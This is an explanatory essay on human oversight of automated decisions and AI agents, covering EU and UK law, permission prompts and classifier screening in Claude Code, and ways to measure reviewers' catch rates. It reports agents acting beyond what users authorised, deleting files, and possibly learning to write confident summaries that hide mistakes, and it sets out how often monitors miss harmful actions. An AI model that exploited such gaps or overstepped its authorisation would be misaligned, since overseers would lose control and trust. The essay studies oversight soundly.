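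The decline may have other explanations, because the researchers compared different patients at different times and didn't randomly assign which doctors used AI. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. After AI was introduced, doctors using it found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had found without it before, which suggests that the patients or working conditions had changed too. The study can't show whether the decline lasts or whether practice reverses it.

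A benefits office can take precautions that take little time without waiting for better evidence. The Dutch draft recommends regularly giving reviewers cases to decide without the algorithm, and includes the question of whether they could still make the decision without it. A caseworker who can no longer do the calculation can't meaningfully check it. Calculating 13 entitlements a month from scratch, at half an hour each, would take 5% of a caseworker's time, though nobody has established how much practice is enough.

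Training should also show reviewers the system's mistakes. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who encountered system errors during training became better at identifying them later. At the benefits office, caseworkers should practise on files with duplicate wages, missing dates and income that the rules disregard, as well as on correctly flagged files. Where nobody can master both the benefit rules and the algorithm, the Dutch draft suggests that caseworkers review difficult files with a colleague who understands the system.

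### What the law requires of the reviewer

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the explicit consent of the person affected. European regulators say that a decision still counts as solely automated if human involvement is only a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

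In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice set out when a credit score is itself an automated decision. According to a letter published by the Dutch senate, the Eerste Kamer (2025), it is one if the decision on someone's application depends mainly on the score, even if a person makes the final decision. An office whose caseworkers almost always follow the score may therefore fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, even if a caseworker signs every letter.

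The Dutch regulator has applied Article 22 to systems that select people for checks, as the benefits office's system does. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised the government that public bodies may use automated risk selection without specific legislation if they investigate and deal with the risk of discrimination beforehand, reassess it periodically, and have people judge the selected cases through meaningful human intervention. It urged the Dutch tax authority in August 2025, in *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan*, to draw up a plan for testing its own selection tools against Article 22.

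The Dutch Data Protection Authority published its final guidance on human intervention in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the guidance calls for manageable workloads, authority to override, training, and monitoring that includes override rates. *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (Digital Government, 2025), a Dutch government notice, describes the guidance as a set of examples and questions to help organisations. Some basic terms remain unclear. Respondents to the consultation had asked for clearer definitions of a "decision" and of a significant effect (Dutch Data Protection Authority, *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst*, 2025).

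The EU's AI Act approaches the reviewer from another direction. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate to the circumstances, the people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
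- intervene or stop the system safely.

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. Sterz and colleagues find most of their conditions in these rules, but little about fitting intentions. They also point out that the list in Article 14 does not mention the system's input. A caseworker could interpret the output correctly and still miss the double filing.

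Article 14 is stricter about systems that use faces or other physical features to identify people at a distance. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum authorities where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Either reviewer can block a false match, though two people comparing the same blurred photograph may well make the same mistake.

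These high-risk duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved them to December 2, 2027, for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as assessing eligibility for public benefits, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 22 applies in the meantime.

The UK has rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Meaningful involvement takes a decision outside a general restriction in the EU, whereas the UK now generally allows solely automated decisions unless they rely on especially sensitive data, such as health records. For other significant decisions in the UK, the test mainly determines whether the organisation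 owes people safeguards such as information, a chance to object and human intervention. The UK regulator had already said in its 2020 guidance that a decision isn't exempt from the rules just because a person has "rubber-stamped" it.

That guidance also treated frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that a decision was really automated. This can be misleading, because if only 2% of the benefits office's flags were wrong, a perfect reviewer would agree with the other 98%. Records of what reviewers opened, whom they rang and why they made each decision would be better evidence of meaningful involvement.

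### Green's objection

Green argues that legal duties of this kind can make matters worse. He examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised that people must keep their discretion, and seven required meaningful human involvement, though none defined it precisely.

He objects that most research suggests people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them. They follow wrong advice, override good advice, and often don't benefit from explanations. If so, he argues, the requirement reassures the public without removing the danger. It also lets agencies adopt systems they would otherwise have to defend on their merits, and blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

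Green finds this reasoning in a 2016 ruling by Wisconsin's supreme court. The court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green argues that a tool can improve sentences only if it changes some of them. If the court didn't trust the tool to change a sentence, he sees no reason to show judges its scores.

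He proposes that an agency should have to make its case before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. It would first show that the use doesn't cross a line such as violating basic rights. It would then consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

| | Little need for individual judgement | Great need for individual judgement |
|---|---|---|
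| Trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | Only people decide |

In the benefits office, adding up wages belongs on the left of this table, and deciding whether a claimant had a reasonable excuse for reporting income late belongs on the right. If the agency wants people and the algorithm to work together, it would have to test the combination, usually with members of the public first and then with the staff who would do the work. It would publish the results, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Green's model for this approval is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

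Green's evidence dates from 2022 and earlier. The two large syntheses by Vaccaro and colleagues have since supported part of his case, but they also found a gain over people working alone, which is the comparison that matters to an agency whose alternative is to return to manual decisions. Green's proposed tests could also mislead, because members of the public in a laboratory can't ring a claimant's employer and so might fail at a task that caseworkers do well. Allegheny County's call screeners, whom Green mentions as an exception, relied on this kind of outside information.

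### The case for keeping the duties

Sterz and colleagues reply to critics such as Green that human oversight shouldn't be dismissed before establishing what makes it effective. On their account, a caseworker with three seconds and no access to the records was never an effective reviewer, so their failure isn't evidence against reviewers who have what they need. This argument risks circularity, because anyone could explain away every failure by finding a missing condition afterwards. An office can avoid this by specifying beforehand how much time, access and authority its reviewers will have, then measuring how many errors they catch.

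Legal duties also give people outside the organisation a way to challenge it. Austria's regulator could dispute the employment service's claim that its advisers would decide, and the Dutch regulator could ask the tax authority to examine its selection tools. Sterz and colleagues add that the AI Act's penalties give organisations a strong incentive to comply. Without a legal duty, an agency could remove its reviewers, and Michigan's experience suggests that having no reviewers can be worse than having poor ones.

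Green also opposes letting the algorithms run alone. His proposal differs from the AI Act on what should happen while nobody knows whether the reviewers are effective. Under the Act, an organisation will be able to use a high-risk system if it has appropriate oversight measures, and a court may later have to decide whether those measures were effective. Green would keep the system out of use until the agency had evidence that its reviewers were effective. For a system that stops people's payments, his rule seems better, because some of the evidence can be gathered quickly. Five caseworkers could each review 60 old files with known answers in a combined 75 hours, including telephone calls. It would be harder to justify delaying a system that only raises payments that are too low.

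In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (automated decision-making), Goldenfein questions whether it makes sense to argue about human oversight in general. He criticises experiments for being too artificial, philosophical work for ignoring real systems, and much policy research for treating all oversight as equivalent. He argues that the law creates at least three different jobs. It can make a person the final decision-maker, the operator of a system, or an input to a supply chain. Each job gives the person a different relationship to the organisation that controls the technology, and has different consequences when something goes wrong.

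Goldenfein also says that studies consistently find no improvement in performance from human oversight. This is too strong, given the success of Allegheny's screeners and the gains over people working alone. His more useful claim is that organisations use oversight rules as a management tool, to balance compliance with efficiency and to distribute liability. This would help explain why the rules remain popular even where reviewers catch few errors. Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. If the reported figures are right, Cigna got a doctor to sign each rejection in 1.2 seconds. A rule that specified what the doctor had to read before signing would have been much harder to satisfy in that time.

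## Approving the actions of AI agents

A flag or a rejected claim is one output about one case, and a reviewer can judge it by reading the case file. An AI agent produces a long series of outputs, mostly commands to a computer, and each command changes the conditions for the next.

Suppose the benefits office asks an agent to remove duplicate wage filings from its records. The agent searches the wage table, opens some files, writes a short script, tries it on ten entries and then runs it on the rest. Every step looks ordinary, but the script treats any two equal payments in a month as duplicates, so it also deletes valid filings for people paid every two weeks. The employee who approves the last command sees only the name of a script that the agent wrote several steps earlier.

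Other actions do harm only in combination. Saving a list of claimants to a file is harmless, and so is uploading a table to a website that formats it, but if the table is the list of claimants, the upload discloses their information to the website.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that a person supervising an agent has to keep track of its plan, the tools it uses and its results so far, which arrive faster than the person can meaningfully review them. The supervisor is often also the agent's user, with a task of their own to finish. Nobody can test every sequence of actions in advance, because people use agents for their flexibility.

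Small risks also add up over a long task. If each action has a one in 1,000 chance of doing damage, independently of the others, a task of 200 actions has an 18% chance of doing damage at least once.

### From request to execution

Some of the most detailed data on permission prompts come from Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the original default, under which every change to a file and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) needed the user's approval. An action goes through five steps:

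1. The developer describes a task.
2. The language model proposes an action, such as a command or a file edit.
3. The software around the model holds the action and checks it against fixed rules. Reading a file, for example, goes ahead without a prompt.
4. If no rule settles the matter, a prompt shows the developer the action. They can approve it, reject it or tell the software to stop asking about actions of that kind.
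5. If they approve it, the action runs and its result goes back to the model, which proposes the next one.

An approval gate makes an agent wait for a person's approval before it acts, so a developer who goes to lunch may come back to an unfinished task. If the developer rejects a command, the agent may propose another way to reach the same result. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) recommend letting users say whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach.

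An approval prompt typically shows the command an agent wants to run rather than the command's effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a common command that clears out old build files before rebuilding a program. The prompt would look identical in two projects, even if the command deletes only files that the computer can regenerate in one and deletes the source code and its history in the other. The effects can differ because a separate file in the project defines what "clean" means.

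One method runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, then has a second model judge a short report of what happened. If the model blocks the command, the software restores the earlier state. On a benchmark that hid harm inside ordinary-looking tools, this method reduced harmful outcomes to 7.8% of tasks, compared with at least 35.3% for six existing systems. It wrongly blocked 1.0% of matching harmless tasks. The method can't undo effects outside the copy, such as a sent email, so outbound network access was disabled.

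Uninformative prompts also contribute to harm outside benchmarks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that failures of user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 they had approved something that the prompt didn't explain well enough.

### What 1,053 testers approved

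Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure had risen to 97% by August. Anthropic notes that most of the commands were probably safe and routine, so the high acceptance rates don't prove that users were careless.

In the August data, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or set the software to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

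To measure the catch rate directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier, a model that decides whether to block an action. Its published counts give the following breakdown:

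| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone.

Testers blocked about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with *approval fatigue*, the tendency to stop reading prompts after approving many of them. But Anthropic doesn't say how many testers saw that many prompts, or whether the vendor randomized when the commands appeared. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, because the testers who clicked fastest may have been the most likely to reach 50 prompts.

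Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published these results to explain why it was making automated screening the default. The testers also had little to lose, since the project wasn't theirs, and a developer might look harder at a command that threatened their own work. On the other hand, the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and real mistakes are often less obvious. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier blocked harmless commands in this test.

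Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test. The closest independent comparison is Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a simulation in which people outside the software industry supervised an assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading the user's bank transactions, went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked these seven actions 59.6% of the time.

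That is far above 13.6%, but the tasks were very different. Yan's participants made only 18 decisions, read descriptions in plain language and saw an unwanted action every two or three prompts. Some may also have welcomed an extra action, such as a call to the airport, which 30 of 34 approved. The result still suggests people can do much better than Anthropic's testers when prompts are few and easy to understand.

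### What developers say they do

Developers' own accounts also suggest that their attention is uneven. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, 64% of whom said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed the code that agents wrote, the figure was still 61%. A developer can check the finished code thoroughly and still miss that the agent opened a file of passwords, because opening the file leaves no trace in the code.

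Awareness of the risks was not associated with more careful review. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. This difference remained when the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both how many incidents they heard about and how many actions they approved. Developers who gave agents more freedom didn't compensate with more safeguards. Only 20% of respondents reported logging or auditing what their agents did.

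Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Nearly half of the 107 said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them and a fifth approved by default. Most (77%) looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. One interviewee said that stopping to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

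Both surveys relied on volunteers describing their own habits, and people may overstate how carefully they read. But the answers suggest that requiring approval is a much better check on some actions than on others, even when the same person reviews them.

### Why people reject plans

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. In the August data, users rejected 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission requests.

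A plan describes the work in terms the user understands, and the user sees it before the agent has done much. Users may reject a plan just because they want the work done another way, but to reject a command they usually have to spot a problem in a line of code. Many of the rejected plans were probably harmless, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch problems. People who ask for plans may also be more careful than those who don't.

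People seem better able to judge whether an agent has understood the task than whether a command is safe. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they stepped in while an agent was working, the most common reason was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), followed by a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

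This makes the plan a good place to ask for approval. If the agent at the benefits office proposed to "delete the second of any two equal payments in a month", a caseworker would probably object that many people get paid every two weeks. The same caseworker would be unlikely to find that mistake in the script.

But a person who approves a plan isn't supervising how the agent carries it out. About half of the developers in the same survey had stepped in because an agent changed more than they had requested. Mitchell and colleagues cite interviews in which experienced developers relied on the agent to follow the plan.

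### Where to put the check

The office could place its approval in five different places:

| Arrangement | What the employee decides | What goes unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | Each command or edit | Whatever the employee approves without reading or understanding |
| Approve the plan | The goal and main steps | Details the plan leaves out, and any departure from it |
| Approve only irreversible or external actions | Deletions, payments, messages and changes to live systems | Damage from many small reversible steps, and actions that the software puts in the wrong category |
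| Set limits beforehand | Which records and tools the agent may use | Harmful actions within the limits |
| Let a second model screen actions | The actions that the model passes on | Harmful actions that the model lets through |

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more of an agent's actions to a person for approval can make the result worse, even though approving every action looks the safest. It bases this on a model of a reviewer who tires, not on an experiment with people. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a week and 20 are harmful. An employee who reviewed all of them with the testers' catch rate of 13.6% would stop about three harmful actions. If the employee reviewed only the 50 riskiest actions, including 12 of the harmful ones, and caught half of those 12, they would stop six.

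According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft told a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person for approval. Teams that let a model screen most actions also require a person to approve some of them. In *Running auto mode in production*, Anthropic's account of three customers, Vorwerck (2026) describes a manager who doesn't let the agent message other people without approval, and an engineer who checks every action by hand when working on live infrastructure.

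You can't always tell from the type of action whether it can be undone. Editing one wage entry is easy to undo if the office notices. But if the agent edits 4,000 entries and the payment software uses them overnight, restoring the table won't undo the wrong payments, which may leave people short on rent. The office would have to treat the nightly payment run as the irreversible step and require approval before it.

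Limits set before an agent starts don't depend on anyone paying attention while it works. The office could give its agent a copy of the wage table and no access to the internet or the payment software. The agent could still ruin the copy, but an employee could compare it with the original before anything reached a claimant. The independent developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant prompts don't produce safe behaviour, but prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

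Limits work only if people set them. Another group in Yan's experiment chose a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. This group blocked about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 59.6% for the group that reviewed each action individually. Participants had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 such actions that went through.

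Yan calls this a gap between expressing a preference and committing to a rule. It isn't clear why these participants approved more. They may have felt that the rules already protected them, but Yan didn't test this. Yan also later added some participants to this group without random assignment. An office can avoid the problem by having a manager set firm limits on a few actions instead of offering each employee an "ask me" option.

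### Screening by a second model

Claude Code's *auto mode* replaces most approval prompts with a classifier. Read-only actions and edits to project files go ahead without screening. The classifier judges most of the rest in two stages. A fast check flags actions that might be dangerous, and a slower check decides whether to block them. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

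If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software prompts the user. The user therefore sees only a small and rather unusual part of the work. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that newer versions start in auto mode on every plan.

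How many harmful actions the classifier misses depends heavily on the test:

| Test | What it used | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised | 17% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | The dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | Actions beyond the user's authorisation in deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% |

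The 17% is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't authorise overwriting its history. The March article says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and the August article still recommends such review.

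The 81% comes from the first independent evaluation, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the target, extent or risk of the action wasn't. More than a third of the 253 actions that changed something were edits within the project, which the classifier never checked. Among the actions it checked, it allowed 70% of the harmful ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones. Anthropic had found that the system blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in its own employees' ordinary work.

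Ji and colleagues don't regard their result as contradicting Anthropic's, because the tasks were so different. They didn't test people on the same requests, so their study can't show whether a person would have done better. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since then. An office should still expect results closer to those in the Ji study if it gives its agent vague instructions than if it names the exact records and changes.

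The main argument for automated screening is its consistency, more than its judgement. In Anthropic's test, the classifier caught the same share of harmful actions however long the session lasted. In the earlier example of 200 actions, the testers' catch rate would reduce the chance of damage from 18% to about 16%, while the classifier's would reduce it to about 2%. But if the classifier missed 81% of harmful actions, the chance would be about 15%, only slightly lower than with the testers.

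Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, with a model grading the harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so the difference may partly reflect who chose each mode and for what work.

Screening does not settle who is responsible for the agent's actions. If the classifier lets the agent delete the wrong wage records, no employee will have seen the command. The engineer who checks live infrastructure by hand says he does so because "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." The office should decide beforehand who answers for actions that nobody reviewed, and give that person control over the agent's limits.

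### How supervising agents wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents tire the people supervising them, and that extended use of AI also weakens the abilities supervision requires, including critical thinking, situational awareness and the practised skills that Bainbridge expected operators to lose.

Training agents on user approvals may create a feedback loop. Companies often train models on human feedback, and a tired user tends to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim. If a company counts that approval as success, training can make the agent's summaries even more confident and easier to skim, which makes later users less likely to find a mistake.

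Their position paper contains no new experiment and presents the loop as a risk rather than an observed effect. Some of its evidence comes from activities quite unlike supervision, such as writing essays with a chatbot. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test may reflect fatigue that a break would cure, rather than a lasting loss of ability. But the strain itself is well supported. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers said agents reduced their workload, yet 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding.

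Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for both the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them:

- *Friction at important moments*: users record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind.
- *Better decisions to review*: the agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all the changes together, while software checks whatever needs no judgement.
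- *Monitoring*: the organisation watches for reviews that get faster as the work gets more complex, and for reviewers who no longer ask for information.
- *Training*: people regularly do the task without AI and learn to notice when their attention is flagging.
- *Workload*: people take enforced breaks, rotate between tasks and share long sessions.
- *Roles*: reviewers have the expertise to judge the work, don't benefit from approving it and have no output targets that discourage scrutiny.

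They acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is also workplace surveillance, and that a manager could misuse the data to judge employees' performance. Reviewers might also learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing more carefully, for example by leaving a file open longer.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents to read, while an agent's user has to authorise actions that are part of a long plan. Others expect better explanations and records to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but point out that a tired person may not use them and that no interface can fix a bad shift pattern. They also reject the idea that better-trained models will make supervision unnecessary, arguing that some failures are unavoidable in a system flexible enough to serve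 people with conflicting needs.

Automated screening fits the advice to save people's attention for decisions that need judgement, but it can make those decisions harder. According to Vorwerck, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. A user who is asked for a decision may first have to reconstruct hours of the agent's work.

The office could therefore process the wage records in batches. A caseworker approves the rule for recognising duplicates, and the agent applies it to 200 entries in a copy of the table. The agent then stops and shows the caseworker each pair of payments it would merge, with the dates and the employer's name. The caseworker can judge these proposed merges without reading code, and the office updates the real records only after that review.

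## Testing whether the supervision works

A manager checking whether reviewers are doing any good will probably look first at how many outputs they change, because the software records every change. At the benefits office, half of the wrong flags get through review, even though the reviewers' 9.5% rate of changes looks reassuring next to the 10% of flags that are wrong.

### Why the override rate misleads

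Very different reviewers would produce the same override rate on 10,000 flags:

| Reviewers | Catch rate | False override rate | Override rate | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly perfect | 95% | 0% | 9.5% | 50 |
| The office's reviewers | 50% | 5% | 9.5% | 950 |
| Cancelling flags at random | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 1,760 |

The bail judges described earlier were a real case of this, since the good and bad ones overrode the algorithm about equally often.

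A very low rate, like that of the Polish job centres, is also ambiguous. It may mean that the system is excellent or that people rely on it too much, as the law firm DLA Piper points out in *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026). The rate is most useful as a warning of change. If it doubles in a week, somebody should find out what has changed in the system, the cases or the staff.

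### More informative measures

The catch rate and the false override rate together show what reviewers add. Calculating either requires knowing which flags were wrong, so the office has to investigate a sample of cases thoroughly or plant cases whose correct answers it already knows.

Time per case is easier to collect and can show that a check wasn't done. A caseworker who closes a file in 20 seconds hasn't phoned an employer. A long review is much weaker evidence that the checks were done, because the caseworker may have left the file open while doing something else.

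The office can also give the same files to two reviewers who don't see each other's decisions. Raw agreement is a poor measure because most flags are right and reviewers usually let them stand. Two people who each cancelled 9.5% of flags at random would agree 83% of the time. Two of the office's actual reviewers would agree about 86% of the time if their mistakes were independent. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. For these reviewers it is about 0.2, where 1 is perfect agreement. A low kappa means that a claimant's result depends on who opens the file. Even when kappa is high, both reviewers may be wrong, for example because the same duplicated wage entry misled them.

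The office should calculate all of these for different groups of claimants, because an average can hide the fact that nobody catches the errors in one group's cases. Some decisions have no agreed answer to measure errors against. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether a reviewer of hiring decisions would be bound by the software provider's idea of fairness, and they argue that the accepted answer can change over time. They conclude that, for now, only expert testimony can prove that automation bias affected a decision. That seems too pessimistic for wage records, where the office can establish the facts and count the mistakes, but more plausible for judgements such as whether a claimant had a reasonable excuse.

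### Separating ability from readiness to override

Suppose a manager tells reviewers to be more suspicious of the system, and the share of wrong flags they catch rises from 50% to 75%. They may have become better at recognising wrong flags, or they may just be cancelling more flags, including correct ones. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, distinguishes between these explanations. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied it to people looking for inaccurate and unfair outputs.

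The theory treats each file as giving the reviewer some amount of evidence that the flag is wrong. Wrong flags give more on average, but the two kinds overlap. *Sensitivity*, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages. The *criterion* is the amount of evidence at which the reviewer decides to cancel, so a higher criterion means a more reluctant reviewer. With *H* for the catch rate and *F* for the false override rate:

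*d′* = Z(*H*) − Z(*F*)

criterion = −½ [Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)]

Z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, 50% becomes 0, 75% becomes 0.67 and 5% becomes −1.64. The next table compares the office's current reviewers with two ways of reaching a 75% catch rate. Harm covers all 10,000 flags and counts a wrongly stopped payment as five times as bad as an overpayment that continues.

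| Reviewers | Catch rate | False override rate | *d′* | Criterion | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 50% | 5% | 1.64 | 0.82 | 2,950 |
| More willing to cancel | 75% | 16.6% | 1.64 | 0.15 | 2,744 |
| Better at telling flags apart | 75% | 5% | 2.32 | 0.49 | 1,700 |

Telling reviewers to be suspicious can move them from the first row to the second. That raises errors from 950 to 1,744 but still reduces the harm slightly, because fewer people wrongly lose their payments. To reach the third row, reviewers need a way to tell wrong flags from right ones, such as checking the dates of the wage entries or calling the employer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to language models that check other models' work, likewise argues that a single accuracy score can't distinguish better judgement from greater suspicion, and that the two require opposite design changes.

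An accuracy score can hide such a shift. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people decide whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. One group worked alone, three saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and one could explore the evidence but got no recommendation. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but all three groups that saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that the theme was there than people working alone did. The group that only explored the evidence showed no clear shift, but it took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for people given only a recommendation.

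In the benefits office, the equivalent would be confirming an overpayment on weaker evidence because the system had suggested one. Participants who knew more about the task performed better, but their criterion was no different. All the participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, so the study is weak evidence that expert caseworkers are equally susceptible.

The formulas assume that the evidence for right and wrong flags is equally spread out, which may not be true. An office that finds the theory too abstract can get most of the benefit by always reporting the catch rate and the false override rate together.

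### Planting errors in the queue

A *seeded error* is an output the office knows is wrong and places among real outputs to see whether reviewers catch it. Suppose the office wants to plant 200 seeded errors.

The best test cases come from errors the system has made. Staff can take old cases in which a flag turned out to be wrong, change the names and dates, and keep the usual mix of causes. If they use only errors that a reviewer or claimant noticed, the test will be too easy, because the hardest errors are the ones nobody found. The random sample of unreviewed flags, in which staff ring every employer, is a better source. The office should include errors that no reviewer could have exposed if it wants to estimate how many errors get through, and leave them out if it wants to know how well reviewers use the evidence they have.

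The planted files have to look like the others and arrive at ordinary times. At 50 a month for four months, they would add about 2% to the 2,600 files that reviewers read each month. Reviewers should know that the office runs these tests, but not which files are planted. A caseworker is right to phone the employer, but the call would reveal the test unless the number in the file reaches a colleague who knows what to say.

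Nothing in the test may affect a real person. Each planted file needs an identifier that the caseworker can't see and that makes the payment and letter software reject the file. The office should test the identifier on one file before planting the rest. After the caseworker decides, the screen can show that the file was a test and what was wrong with it.

If reviewers cancel 100 of the 200 wrong flags, the catch rate is 50%. The 95% interval, with *n* planted errors and a measured rate of *H*, is approximately:

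*H* ± 1.96 × √(*H*(1 − *H*)/*n*)

That gives about 43% to 57%. The office would need to plant 800 errors to halve the width of the interval. Estimates for smaller groups are less certain. If reviewers caught 90 of the 150 errors planted in employees' files (60%) but only 10 of the 50 in files of people with compensation payments (20%), the interval for the second rate would be about 11% to 33%. The gap between the two rates would still be too large to attribute to chance.

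The office also needs to measure false overrides, which seeded errors can't measure, by testing reviewers on flags it knows to be right. If reviewers wrongly cancelled 10 out of 200 such flags, the false override rate would be 5%, with an interval of about 3% to 9%. Above a rate of 5.6%, reviewing all 10,000 flags would add more errors than it removes. The interval includes that rate, so the office would need a larger sample to know whether review reduces errors overall.

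These intervals account only for chance, not for planted errors being easier to catch than real ones or for reviewers becoming more alert when errors are more common. Fifty extra errors hardly change the error rate in a queue where 30% of flags are already wrong, but they would almost double it in a queue where 2% are wrong, and the test would then probably overstate how well reviewers catch errors.

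### False threats in airport baggage

Airports have planted errors in this way for decades. While a security officer looks at X-rays of passengers' bags, software projects a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb onto some of them, typically 1% to 4%. When the officer flags an item as suspicious, the system immediately shows whether it was a projection. The officer must then re-examine the bag without the projected image, so that the test doesn't cause a real weapon to be missed.

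These scores do seem to reflect how well officers find real prohibited items. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1,199,838 false threats shown to 728 officers at one European airport over four years. In almost 1,200 tests, officers who found more of the false threats were also more likely to find real prohibited items that undercover testers tried to carry through. Earlier evidence was weaker. A 2017 study they cite found a modest correlation between the two kinds of test in one set of data and none in another.

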